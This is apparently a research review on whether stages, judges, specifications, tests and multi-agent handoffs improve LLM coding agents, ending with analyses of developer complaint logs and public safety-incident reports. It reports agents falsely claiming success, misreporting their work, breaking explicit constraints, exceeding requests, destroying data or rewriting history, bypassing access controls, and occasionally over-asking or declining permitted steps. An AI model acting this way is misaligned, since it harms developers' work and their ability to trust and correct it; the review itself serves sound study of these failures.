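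2. It installs the analysis tool and tries it on something small.
3. It builds the target project and prepares any files the tool needs.
4. It runs the tool on the project and saves the output.

Code outside the model controls only the first transition, which happens when the new container responds to a command. After that, the agent says when it has finished each stage. At the end, a model judge reviews the commands, the recent results and the location of the output files. It looks for proof that the tool ran on the right project, and compares the output with an example based on the tool's documentation. If the judge rejects the agent's claim that it has finished, the agent gets the reason and continues working.

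The researchers compared AnalysisAgent with three less structured agents, using four inexpensive models, and checked the results by hand. On average, AnalysisAgent succeeded on 79% of tasks, compared with 57% for ExecutionAgent, which specialises in setting up software environments, 37% for mini-SWE-agent, which runs a simple loop, and 10% for an agent that writes whole scripts in advance. With DeepSeek-V3.2, mini-SWE-agent reported success on every task but had actually succeeded on only 57%.

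One of mini-SWE-agent's failures shows what stages are meant to prevent. While analysing curl, a program for transferring data, the agent mixed software installation with attempts at analysis and wasted 17 of its 25 steps on installers that blocked each other. The analysis eventually worked and found three warnings, but a leftover status message led the agent to treat the run as a failure.

AnalysisAgent's lead over mini-SWE-agent was 45 percentage points with the weakest model, GPT-5-nano, and still 31 with the best performer, Gemini-3-Flash. However, the researchers designed AnalysisAgent after studying how the other agents failed at this kind of task, while the other agents were built for different kinds of work. The overall comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the lead comes from using stages and how much from designing an agent for the task.

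To see what each part contributed, the researchers removed the parts one at a time and ran each version once with DeepSeek-V3.2. The counts below are calculated from their reported percentages.

| Version | Claimed success | Confirmed by hand | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AnalysisAgent | 34 of 35 | 31 | $0.34 |
| Judge runs on a different model | 31 | 28 | $0.36 |
| No judge | 27 | 24 | $0.31 |
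| No stages | 26 | 21 | $0.45 |
| Full logs | 23 | 18 | $0.37 |

The largest loss came from giving AnalysisAgent full logs, a change that has little to do with constraints. AnalysisAgent normally shortens long logs to the beginning, the end and the lines that match any of 70 known failure patterns. With the full logs, it often missed the line that explained the problem.

Removing the stages led to ten fewer successes and raised the cost per task by about a third. But it also removed the separate instructions and tool limits for each stage, so any of these three changes could account for the worse results. The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of enforced order in particular, because the agent controlled two of the three transitions even in the staged version.

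The judge is easier to isolate because the version without it stopped when the agent claimed to be done. Confirmed successes fell by seven without the judge. The number of unconfirmed claims was three in both versions, though it should have risen without the judge if the judge works by catching false claims. Most of the lost successes were runs that never claimed to have finished, and the lack of a check on claims can hardly explain those. Luck may therefore have played a part in the difference.

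A judge that ran on a different model from the agent did no better than one that ran on the same model. The difference was three tasks, which could be chance, so a gate may still miss the same errors as the model it checks. The judge also saw only a package of commands and results, not the agent's reasoning, and this difference in evidence may matter more than which model the judge runs on.

*OpenGame* has better evidence on how many repair attempts to give an agent after a failed check. Without automatic repairs, its score for running properly was 58.4. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds of repair, and the gains had begun to level off by the fifth. This fits the earlier calculation that a few retries provide most of the benefit. Adding checks before the first build, such as whether image names in the code matched the image files, raised the score from 69.5 to 72.4.

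### Specifications before code

*Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) explains that GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro both prescribe a series of documents, usually a specification, a plan or design, and a list of tasks, before the agent writes any code. Even the closest tests of Spec Kit do not run the obvious experiment, which is to give one agent the same tasks with and without these documents.

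In *Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026), the agents wrote specifications in both conditions, and in one of them they also had to look for relevant evidence in the repository at each stage and check each document against it. Over 128 runs on 32 features, these extra steps raised a model judge's score by 0.15 on a scale from 1 to 5. On SWE-bench Lite, they improved the result by 1.7%, to 58.2%, which is at most about five of the 300 tasks. This suggests that keeping a specification consistent with the code has a small benefit, but it doesn't show whether the agents needed a specification.

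Other accounts have no comparison group. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes a four-month trial, not intended as a controlled experiment, in which 14 engineers used Spec Kit on three web projects. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* recounts a project in which an agent refined its specification 14 times and then checked the code against the final version 17 times. This process fixed 201 defects before a person first ran the program. The same agent might have introduced fewer defects, or found them sooner, by writing the code and testing it straight away.

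*Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 87 studies and other records, includes a small direct comparison. In an experiment called SpecTra, GPT-4o translated 24 functions of `cat`, a standard Unix command, from C into Rust. Its first attempt was acceptable for 10 functions without added specifications, 8 when it received several kinds of specification at once and 11 when it received them in stages. These differences are too small to support a conclusion, although they show that more specification isn't automatically better.

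The evidence for specification-first work still consists mostly of individual examples, such as the Django task in which Expert–Executor corrected a plan before any code existed. A comparison on SWE-bench could understate the benefit of a specification, because people have already screened the benchmark's issues for clarity. A specification has more to add when a customer's request is vague.

### Tests before code

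In *test-driven development*, a programmer writes a test that fails, changes the code until the test passes, and then tidies up the code. The mug pipeline began this way, and coding agents can follow the same routine.

In an experiment called TDAD, Liang and colleagues ran Qwen3-Coder-30B on 100 tasks. The agent resolved 31 tasks with no special guidance, 31 with instructions to work test-first, and 29 when it also received information about which existing tests its changes might affect. The damage to existing behaviour varied more. With no guidance, the patches broke 6.1% of tests, compared with 9.9% with the test-first instructions and 1.8% with the added information.

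The instruction to work test-first didn't help here and may have done harm, while information about the relevant tests seemed to help. The share of tasks with at least one broken test didn't fall in the same way, so the added information may have mainly prevented a few very destructive patches.

Other results in the survey are mixed. With Claude Code and Haiku 4.5, one set of test-first instructions raised successes from three to four out of 14 tasks and increased token use from 83,000 to 148,000 per task. Another set lowered successes from eight to seven out of ten and reduced token use by more than a third. These one-task differences are very weak evidence of any effect on success rates.

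Models can also have trouble inferring what to do from tests. In one experiment, Qwen3.6-27B always followed each of two rules when the rule was stated in words. When it had to infer the rule from tests, it switched correctly between the two in only 60.6% of cases. A failing test may therefore be a poor way to explain what the user wants, even if it works well as a gate.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, studied whether agents benefit from writing tests. They ran mini-SWE-agent on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and changed only the part of the prompt about new test files. They encouraged two models that could have written more tests to do so, and told two that nearly always wrote tests to stop.

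| Model | Change to the prompt | Tasks resolved before | Tasks resolved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the differences in resolved tasks was statistically significant. GPT-5.2 went from writing test files on 2.4% of tasks to nearly all of them, but resolved no more tasks overall. The losses for Kimi and DeepSeek may be real but small. For Kimi, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2.

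The agents could still run the repository's own tests in every condition, so the experiment doesn't show that testing is useless. It also doesn't show whether writing tests before the patch helps, since the prompts allowed the agents to write them afterward. Many of the test files also checked very little. Claude Opus 4.5, which Chen and colleagues examined separately, wrote about 20 statements per task that printed a value and only about five that checked one. Printing a value can help an agent understand a program, but it doesn't make a test fail when the patch is wrong.

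Generated tests were more useful in Agentless, where a program used them to choose between patches. Agentless used a much weaker model, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that generated tests help most when something outside the model acts on the results.

GPT-5.2's total did not change, but it solved 27 tasks that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved. Across the four models, between 8% and 21% of tasks changed outcome. Even if luck caused all of these changes, the same rate would affect only three to eight of the 40 tasks in the KPMG pilot, and some of those would be losses. The pilot's net gain of nine acceptable patches is therefore probably more than luck, although the pilot used different models and tasks.

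### Instructions for the whole repository

Many repositories contain a file of standing instructions for coding agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. It may describe the code, list build and test commands, and set out the project's conventions. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested these files with four combinations of agent and model, on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite and 138 new tasks from 12 less popular repositories whose developers had written such a file.

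Files generated by a model didn't improve the average resolution rate, which fell by 0.5% on SWE-bench Lite and 2% on the new tasks, while the cost rose by 20% and 23%, respectively. Files from the developers raised the rate by 2.4% and the cost by up to 19%. All three changes in the resolution rate were within the range of chance.

The files changed how the agents worked. When a file mentioned `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it an average of 1.6 times per task, compared with less than once per hundred tasks otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files. This extra work explains the higher cost but rarely changed the result. Repository overviews, which are among the most common contents of these files, didn't help agents reach the relevant code sooner.

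A smaller experiment with newer models had a similar result. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks from three repositories. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its attempts without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex passed 58.8% without and 56.9% with. The experiment was too small to detect a modest effect, and had only a 57% chance of detecting a difference of 30 percentage points. Its analysis of near misses is more informative. In these attempts, the agents usually had the facts they needed but made a mistake in the design or the code, such as waiting for an expired login to fail when the task was to renew it in advance.

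Specific warnings can still save time. The file for the opshin compiler's repository included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With this file in its instructions, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and finished about 23% sooner. Khatri found this pattern after the fact in only five tasks, so it needs to be replicated.

Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that people should use these files only for requirements that an agent couldn't find elsewhere in the repository. Their benchmark probably undervalues that use, because its hidden tests only check whether the code works. Working code would pass even if it broke a naming convention or used a library that the team was trying to phase out. The evidence therefore counts against using the files to make agents better at solving problems, but it does not show that agents should have no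 written rules.

### Which constraints made a difference

Limits on scope have the strongest results so far. Boundary Contracts doubled the number of acceptable patches, and removing OpenGame's hooks had a larger effect than removing either of the other two constraints tested. Both limits also gave the agent help, in one case likely file names and in the other working code, so only prohibiting edits to certain files would probably improve success rates less. Such a prohibition could still prevent damage, but none of these experiments measured damage directly.

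In experiments that required evidence, AnalysisAgent did better with a judge, and Agentless did better when a program used generated tests to select a patch. Merely asking an agent to write its own tests had no clear effect, so using evidence to decide what passes seems to matter more than the extra testing.

The evidence for a fixed order is weaker. Removing AnalysisAgent's stages worsened its performance, but the same change also removed instructions and tool limits. The experiments on test-first instructions found no consistent gain, and those on Spec Kit haven't yet compared working with a specification to working without one. The best evidence comes from the optical design experiment, where a fixed order helped weaker models and made little difference to the strongest.

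Added instructions reliably changed what agents did but seldom changed how often they succeeded. Boundary Contracts, which were also only text in a prompt, seem to be an exception. This may be because each contract covered one task and named particular files, whereas an AGENTS.md file has to serve every task in the repository. Similarly, in TDAD, information about particular tests reduced the damage, but a general instruction to work test-first did not.

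## Experiments with handoffs between specialised agents

Many pipelines assign each stage to a different *agent*, a model run with its own instructions and context. An analyst agent reads the ticket, a coder agent changes the program and a tester agent checks the change, often with the same model in all three roles. Each agent has a narrower job and less text to read, and the coder doesn't have to judge its own work. However, information that one agent finds reaches the next only if the handoff includes it.

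Dividing the work among agents is a separate choice from fixing its order. Agentless follows a fixed order without roles, while some agent teams decide the order as they go. A test that compares a role-based pipeline with a single agent loop changes both, so it can't show which change caused a difference in results.

### MetaGPT and ChatDev

MetaGPT and ChatDev both divide software development among specialised agents and fix the order of the phases in code. In MetaGPT, the agents pass on documents. A product manager writes the requirements, an architect turns them into a design, a project manager divides the design into tasks, an engineer writes the code and a tester checks it. In ChatDev, two agents at a time, such as a programmer and a reviewer, discuss one phase until they settle on an answer, which then goes to the next pair.

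According to *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the main claim for MetaGPT was that a structured workflow limits "hallucination cascades", in which one agent invents a fact and the others build on it. But a handoff document can stop a cascade only if something checks it against the facts, much as UCAgent's checker looks for invented features.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) later found that ChatDev completed only 25% of a set of small programming projects. The agent teams in the study often checked their work superficially. One chess program compiled but had bugs when it ran, because no agent had tested it against the rules of chess.

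The researchers tried two repairs on ChatDev. Some agents had been ending discussions that a more senior role should have settled, so the researchers rewrote the prompts to give the senior agent the final decision, and the success rate rose from 25% to 34.4%. They also let work repeat the phases until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that it satisfied every review, up to a maximum number of rounds. With this change, the rate was 40.6%. These percentages would fit 8, 11 and 13 successes in 32 projects, so luck could account for much of the improvement.

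The new route kept ChatDev's roles but let work return to an earlier stage and added a check that it had to pass. Because the route added no specialists, any benefit came from the control flow and the extra rounds of work. ChatDev still failed most of the projects after both repairs.

### How agent teams fail

The repairs were based on MAST, a taxonomy of 14 ways agent teams fail. Cemri and colleagues developed it with human experts, using about 150 traces, or records of runs. They then used a model to label 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. The table shows each category's share of the failures they recorded.

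| Category | Share | Most common failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design and specification | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Coordination between agents | 32.3% | Acting against the agent's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), failing to ask for clarification (6.8%) |
| Verification | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

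Coordination failures made up nearly a third of all failures, but they may not all result from the division of labour, since a single agent can also drift off a task or act against its own reasoning. Two types of failure in this category clearly need a second agent, and both were rare. Ignoring another agent's input accounted for 1.9% of failures and withholding information for 0.85%. The true shares may be higher, since an omission leaves little sign in the record.

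In one case of withheld information, a supervisor told an agent to log in to a phone application with an email address. The agent had learned from the documentation that the username had to be a phone number but didn't report this. The supervisor didn't ask, and the login kept failing.

MAST has no comparison group of single agents, so it can't show whether teams fail more often. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, note that such benchmark traces include no real developer who could correct the agent or change the request. MAST's failure shares have also changed between revisions, and *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still gives the older figures of 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%, from an analysis of just over 200 traces.

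Separating the agents more completely changes which failures are possible. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), agents with private contexts have no shared conversation history to lose. But an agent may never discover that another agent has the ability it needs, or may delegate a job and then fail to use the result.

### A conclusion without its evidence

Suppose an online shop's customers can't check out with foreign phone numbers, because a function called `clean_phone` removes the plus sign. An analyst agent looks for other code that depends on the function and sends this to the coder agent:

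```
Only the checkout uses clean_phone(). It is safe to keep the plus sign.
```

The coder makes the change, the tester runs the checkout's tests, and they all pass. That night, the program that texts customers about their deliveries crashes, because it also uses `clean_phone` and expects only digits. The analyst had searched only the website's folder. Its context included that limit, but the handoff didn't, so the coder had no particular reason to doubt the analyst's conclusion.

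The analyst should have sent the evidence as well:

```
claim:     only the checkout uses clean_phone()
evidence:  searched web/ for calls to clean_phone
           1 match: web/checkout.py, line 88
```

The coder can now see that the search left out the rest of the repository. A gate could also repeat the search across every folder and reject the handoff when it finds a second match in `jobs/send_texts.py`. *Maat* (2026) describes fixed checks at handoffs, such as whether every required field is present and whether the things named in one handoff match those in the next. Requiring an evidence field would catch a missing search but not one that was too narrow, so a program or a reader still has to check what the field contains.

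*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar failure in forecasting rather than software. In one case, the later stages of a sequential pipeline didn't check whether the evidence from earlier stages had any substance, and the pipeline still produced a confident probability.

More fields also give a model more ways to get the format wrong. In AgentVerse, one agent must recruit others in a fixed format. *MASLab* (2025) reports that, with a small Qwen model, format errors caused more than half of AgentVerse's failures on two of three benchmarks. Stronger models should make fewer such errors.

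### One agent or a team on the same budget

A team of agents may outperform a single agent only because it does more work. A fairer test fixes the budget, which can be used either to give one agent more computation or to run several agents. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) calls the first option scaling up and the second scaling out.

Kim and colleagues ran the largest such test, with 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work alone and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator hands out the work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate, and a hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct discussion between agents. The systems had the same prompts, tools and reasoning budget.

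The table gives average success rates on three of the six benchmarks.

| Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% | 60.9% | 60.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% | 33.2% | 34.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% | 49.4% | 51.1% |

Teams of agents did well on financial analysis because the work divides easily. One agent can read a company's filings while others follow the news and study its operations, and none needs another's answer before starting.

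In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralised team assigned the recipe lookup, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents. The lookup took only one step and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the crafting agent did anything useful. Messages between the agents used up budget that the single agent could use for the task.

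The results for bug fixing fell between these two, with every kind of team scoring one to eight percentage points below the single agent. Each combination of model and design attempted only 20 tasks, so each score is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. Averaging over eight models reduces this uncertainty, but the hybrid and centralised teams trailed the single agent by less than two points, which is still too little to interpret. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, the single agent scored 34.4%, the independent team 35.0% and the centralised team 27.8%.

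The equal budget explains part of the teams' difficulty. All the designs averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, but a centralised team spread them over about 28 turns, while a single agent took seven. Single agents and centralised teams had nearly the same overall success rate, but the single agents achieved about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens. The teams evidently used extra tokens that the matched budget didn't cover, which makes their results on software look even less efficient.

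Kim and colleagues estimate that errors multiply by a factor of 17.2 in independent teams but only 4.4 in centralised ones, where the orchestrator checks results before combining them. They derived these numbers from the tokens in the traces, but the share of tasks that failed rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. Checking before combining does seem to help, but far less than the larger figures suggest.

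Kim and colleagues used results from all six benchmarks to derive a rule of thumb that a team stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. In 15 of 16 cases on the two software benchmarks, the rule correctly predicted whether the best of the four teams would beat the single agent. However, the effect behind the threshold is not statistically significant after correcting for the small number of benchmarks, so the rule's statistical basis is weaker than this record suggests. If the rule holds, a team would add little on tickets that a current model usually resolves alone.

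Yang and Shi (2026) tested the rule on customer service in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, a preregistered study of about 7,950 simulated conversations. They compared a single agent with a team of three on airline, retail and phone-support cases. In the team, an orchestrator planned and spoke to the customer, a database agent carried out the orchestrator's instructions, and a policy adviser answered questions about the company's rules. All three used the same model as the single agent, and the team had an output-token cap based on the single agent's use.

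The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and subject, and tied in the other. Its success rate was 28 percentage points lower on average. In the two cases where the 45% rule predicted a benefit, the team did worse by 13 and 22 points. Without the cap, it matched the single agent at best, and used 5.5 times as many tokens. The team also did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database, although preventing those was the main reason to have a separate adviser.

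Poor handoffs probably contributed to this result. Only the database agent received the tool descriptions, so the orchestrator had to plan without them. When ordered to change data, the database agent did exactly what the order said only about a quarter of the time. Yang and Shi built a corrected version but didn't run the full experiment with it, so their results are stronger evidence against this team of agents than against such teams in general.

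Other recent comparisons that they cite also favour single agents. Tran and Kiela compared both designs at equal thinking budgets, and the single agent was best or tied at all but the smallest. Jwalapuram and colleagues found that automatically designed teams mostly did worse than asking one model five times and taking the most common answer, even when the teams cost up to ten times as much.

### Structured documents in hardware design

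Unlike these comparisons, *LLM-based Hardware Development with Hierarchical IRs and End-to-End Multi-Agent Workflow* (Yin, Haputhanthri and colleagues, August 2026) tests the documents that a pipeline passes between its stages. Its chip design pipeline turns a written description and a block diagram into working hardware code.

One agent writes an Architectural Sketch, which lists the chip's modules and every connection between them. A second agent writes an Operational Specification, which states what each module does, which signals start each operation, and when its results appear. It also writes a software function that computes the correct answer for each operation. Fixed code rather than a model builds the tests from the specification and the function. The pipeline then generates and tests the smaller modules before joining them into the complete design.

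Yin and colleagues tested the pipeline on seven designs, including a processor, a radio communication system and a neural network accelerator. They also removed each document in turn and asked the same model, GPT-5.4, to write the designs directly.

| Version | Designs completed, out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Write the whole design repeatedly | 1 |
| Write it once, then repair it repeatedly | 2 |
| Pipeline without the Operational Specification | 2 |
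| Pipeline without the Architectural Sketch | 5 |
| Full pipeline | 7 |

Extra model calls don't explain the pipeline's lead. The pipeline never used more than 22 calls or spent more than $1.22 on a design, while the direct versions could continue until they had passed both 25 calls and $1.30.

The documents carry information, but the pipeline also uses them to check later work. Without the sketch, the model wrote each design as a single module, so the pipeline also lost the separate check on each part. Removing the specification probably weakened the tests, since fixed code builds them from it. The results are therefore evidence that documents help when a program can use them to check later work, but weaker evidence that they help when a model only reads them.

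In the experiment that came closest to isolating the effect of reading a specification, the researchers switched off the generated tests and repairs and used 156 small problems. GPT-5 solved 146 of them within five attempts from the original description alone, and 149 when it also had an Operational Specification. These problems left little room for improvement, so a specification might help more on a larger design.

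In a separate experiment, Yin and colleagues simplified the debugging. In the full pipeline, when a module gives the wrong result, one agent chooses internal signals to record, another diagnoses the fault from the recording, and a third repairs the code. The agents can also consult a history of earlier attempts. The researchers replaced this process with a plain loop that returned the faulty code and the error messages to the model that wrote the code. With GPT-5 and both documents still in place, the pipeline completed four designs instead of seven.

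Four is still more than the two that direct repair achieved with the newer GPT-5.4, so the documents and the tests built from them probably help even without specialist debuggers. The experiment doesn't show that debugging needs several agents, because the plain loop also lacked the internal signals and the history, which a single agent could have used.

The same study tested two rival systems on GPT-5.4. MAGE has several agents that write tests and repair code, but it doesn't divide a design into modules. It completed one design, no more than repeated direct generation did. ROME does divide a design into modules, but it completed no designs. After a failed test, it sends the model the test output without the original description, so the model can't detect errors in its initial interpretation of that description.

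Seven designs is a very small sample, and the researchers both chose the designs and wrote the final tests. Each design also came with a detailed specification, and designs like these usually divide into parts with clear connections. A vague bug ticket has neither, so an agent writing an equally precise document about one might have to invent much of it.

### The order of work and the number of agents

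The optical design study helps explain these experiments, because a fixed order helped weaker models there even with only one agent. Kim and colleagues varied the number of agents without imposing a sequence of software stages, and the teams showed no gain on bug fixing. ChatDev's second repair changed the route work took between agents while keeping their roles. Where structure helped in software or hardware design, the likely causes were checks, return paths and usable documents, which a single agent can also have.

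There are still good reasons to use separate agents. Independent parts of a job, such as searches of unrelated services, can run at the same time. A reviewer with a fresh context hasn't already argued for the patch, and an agent that only reads code doesn't need permission to change it. But a ticket's diagnosis, patch and test depend on each other, so splitting them between an analyst, a coder and a tester adds two handoffs without letting any of the work run in parallel.

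A direct test of handoffs would run the same stages, documents and gates twice, once with a new agent for each stage and once with a single agent that keeps its context throughout. Yang and Shi's design includes a similar control for customer service, where one agent goes through the team's cycle of planning and review. A test in software would need to count every token, including those in the handoffs, and use some tickets where an early assumption matters later. A single agent should have its greatest advantage on those tickets, unless the handoffs include the evidence as well as the conclusions.

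## Failure records and the claim that over-autonomy dominates

Many arguments for pipelines assume that coding agents fail mainly because they have too much freedom. Experiments that add or remove a constraint can't settle this, because they measure success on chosen tasks rather than what goes wrong in ordinary work. Developers' session logs, public bug reports and companies' internal records are better evidence, although each leaves out some kinds of failure.

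### What the claim says and who makes it

In *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) call the rush towards full autonomy premature. They want people to guide agents, answer their questions and take control when the stakes are high. They argue that autonomous agents make things up, handle ambiguous goals badly, and leave it unclear who is legally responsible for the harm they cause. The first two problems are limits on ability. Closer supervision may catch the resulting mistakes, but it won't stop agents from making things up.

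Navneet and Chandra (2025), in *Rethinking Autonomy*, describe an "Autonomy-Risk Gradient", in which the risk to people grows with the system's autonomy. They also note that OWASP, a software security non-profit, lists "Excessive Agency" among its top ten threats to LLM applications. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) make the strongest claim in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, concluding from a collection of incidents that the risk of catastrophic failure "scales directly with environmental autonomy".

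None of these works establishes that over-autonomy is the main reason coding agents fail. Listing a threat doesn't show how often it occurs. Even if risk rises with autonomy, most failures could have some other cause.

"Main" can mean most frequent or most harmful, and over-autonomy can be defined narrowly or widely. Suppose the developer of the mug shop asks an agent to correct the rounding and tells it not to edit any tests. The narrow definition covers doing something nobody requested, such as redesigning the receipt. The wide definition also covers breaking an explicit limit, such as by editing a test. A still wider definition would include choosing the shop's rounding rule without asking anyone.

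### Developers' complaints in 20,574 sessions

The largest test of the claim so far comes from Tang and colleagues, who studied logs that developers had made public. The logs cover 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories between September 2024 and April 2026. Some sessions took place in an editor, where the developer sees the code as the agent changes it, and others on the command line, where people tend to give the agent larger tasks.

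GPT-5.4 read each session and extracted every episode in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to its actions. In a second pass, the model discarded 46% of these episodes because the quoted evidence didn't support them, which left 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine. The model then labelled what had gone wrong in each episode.

| What the agent did | All episodes | Editor | Command line |
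|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Botched a command or tool call | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

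About 30% of episodes have more than one label, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

In the narrow sense, over-autonomy is one of the less common complaints, and faulty code appears nearly twice as often. In the wide sense, it is the most common, since broken constraints alone appear in 38.33% of episodes. Because the labels overlap, the share of episodes with a broken constraint, an unrequested action or both could be anywhere from 38.33% to 48.53%, slightly less than half at most.

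Over-autonomy in its widest sense could account for a majority of episodes. In 44.10% of the episodes where the agent misread the developer, the request had left an important gap and the agent filled it with a guess. One developer asked for pagination and got infinite scrolling, with no way to go to the next page. These guesses make up about 12% of all episodes, so including them raises the upper limit to about 60%. But this sense of "over-autonomy" covers almost any decision that a developer later disliked.

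The category of broken constraints also includes cases of too little autonomy. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them to stop, and another declined to take a screenshot although it had a tool for it. Other cases fit the claim well, such as one where the developer wanted a single database column to accept empty values and the agent produced a full migration workflow.

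The cause labels don't show how many constraint violations came from excessive initiative. The model attributed 73.68% of them to "instruction-following failure", a catch-all category for cases in which the agent didn't follow a clear instruction for no visible reason. The agent could have put its own plan first, or it could have lost track of the instruction in a long conversation. The difference matters for the claim that agents fail because they have too much freedom, but it may not matter to a pipeline's designer, because a changed-file check rejects a forbidden edit whatever caused it.

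### How much damage the episodes caused

In 90.50% of episodes, the agent required extra effort from the developer or reduced their trust but did not damage the project or other systems. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to reverse.

Much of the ordinary damage involved faulty code. A quarter of the episodes with faulty code damaged something, and these made up about 720 of the 1,372 damaging episodes. Some also involved a broken constraint or an unrequested action, so faulty code wasn't necessarily the only cause. Still, this fits poorly with the claim that over-autonomy causes most of the harm.

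The 11 worst episodes fit the claim better. In most of them, an agent crossed an explicit limit on its authority, for example by finalising a release without confirmation, or by rewriting the project's history and deleting unsaved work. Five of the 11 episodes affected systems outside the project, compared with about 3% of the episodes that were easy to reverse.

Eleven cases is a very small sample, and some are hard to classify. In one, a developer wanted to let users log in without a password. The agent reconfigured the service that stored the user accounts, which recreated the store and destroyed the existing data. It later proposed changes that would have deleted the store again. The study labels this a broken constraint, on the grounds that the agent should have inferred the constraint once the data loss became visible. One could equally call it a faulty implementation of the developer's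 request.

Severity was also the hardest for the model to judge, and it agreed with the experts on only 64% of a test sample, compared with 84% for the type of problem. When Tang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, the share of damage that was hard to reverse stayed below 2%. The true rate could therefore still be many times higher than 0.07%.

The low rate of lasting damage also depended on people watching. Only 9.33% of episodes have a clear resolution in the logs. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected, and in about 3% it corrected itself without objection. An agent that runs unattended overnight has nobody to object, so its mistakes could go further before anyone noticed.

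### The editor, the command line and the trend over time

On the command line, where agents usually have more freedom, half of all complaints involved a broken constraint. Damaging episodes there also affected outside systems more often than those in the editor (7.82% compared with 1.60%). The same was true of damage to the wider project, such as work committed to the wrong branch (31.03% compared with 12.70%).

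This supports a link between freedom and the kind of harm, but not between freedom and the number of complaints. Episodes were less frequent on the command line, at 0.051 per developer message against 0.132 in the editor, though developers may object less there because they see less of what the agent does. The two groups also used different agents for different tasks, so Tang and colleagues don't attribute the differences to the way of working. When they compared only sessions recorded with the same tool, constraint violations were still more common on the command line, at 44.75% against 32.26% in the editor.

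Between February 2025 and April 2026, complaints per message fell. The share of complaints involving faulty code or unrequested actions also fell, while the share involving broken constraints or false reports rose. This suggests that ordinary coding errors declined faster than broken constraints did, though agents may not have broken constraints more often, since total complaints per message fell. One possible reason is that model developers can train on whether code passes its tests more easily than on whether the agent respected a preference.

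### Complaints that never reached the log

The method can detect a failure only if the developer complained about it in the conversation. It probably undercounts over-autonomy in the narrow sense, because the extraction prompt told the model to ignore unrequested actions unless the developer objected. The second pass then discarded about 2,060 more episodes for the same reason. If all of these counted as overreach, its share would rise from about 10% to 20%, still well below the share for broken constraints. But many of those developers may have been pleased with the extra work or may not have noticed it.

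Faulty code also goes unrecorded, because developers often just correct small mistakes in the editor. They are more likely to complain in writing when an agent ignores an instruction. Since the log undercounts both faulty code and overreach, their order in the table is less certain than the percentages suggest.

The sessions came from people who chose to publish their logs, so early adopters are overrepresented and private company projects are missing. The results also differ from those on benchmarks, where faulty repairs and lack of progress caused most failures.

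### Safety failures in public issue trackers

Al Hasan and Biswas studied public complaints instead of session logs. They collected 16,586 issues from the repositories of 13 code models and tools, including Claude Code. Three language models narrowed these to 789 candidates, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures, meaning unintended harm during ordinary work. The reviewers sorted the failures into 33 types, and one incident could belong to several.

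| Type of failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a constraint or instruction | 221 | 40.4% |
| Destroyed data, code or system files | 134 | 24.5% |
| Bypassed an access control | 100 | 18.3% |
| Lost track of earlier decisions or the state of the project | 89 | 16.3% |
| Claimed to have done something without evidence | 86 | 15.7% |

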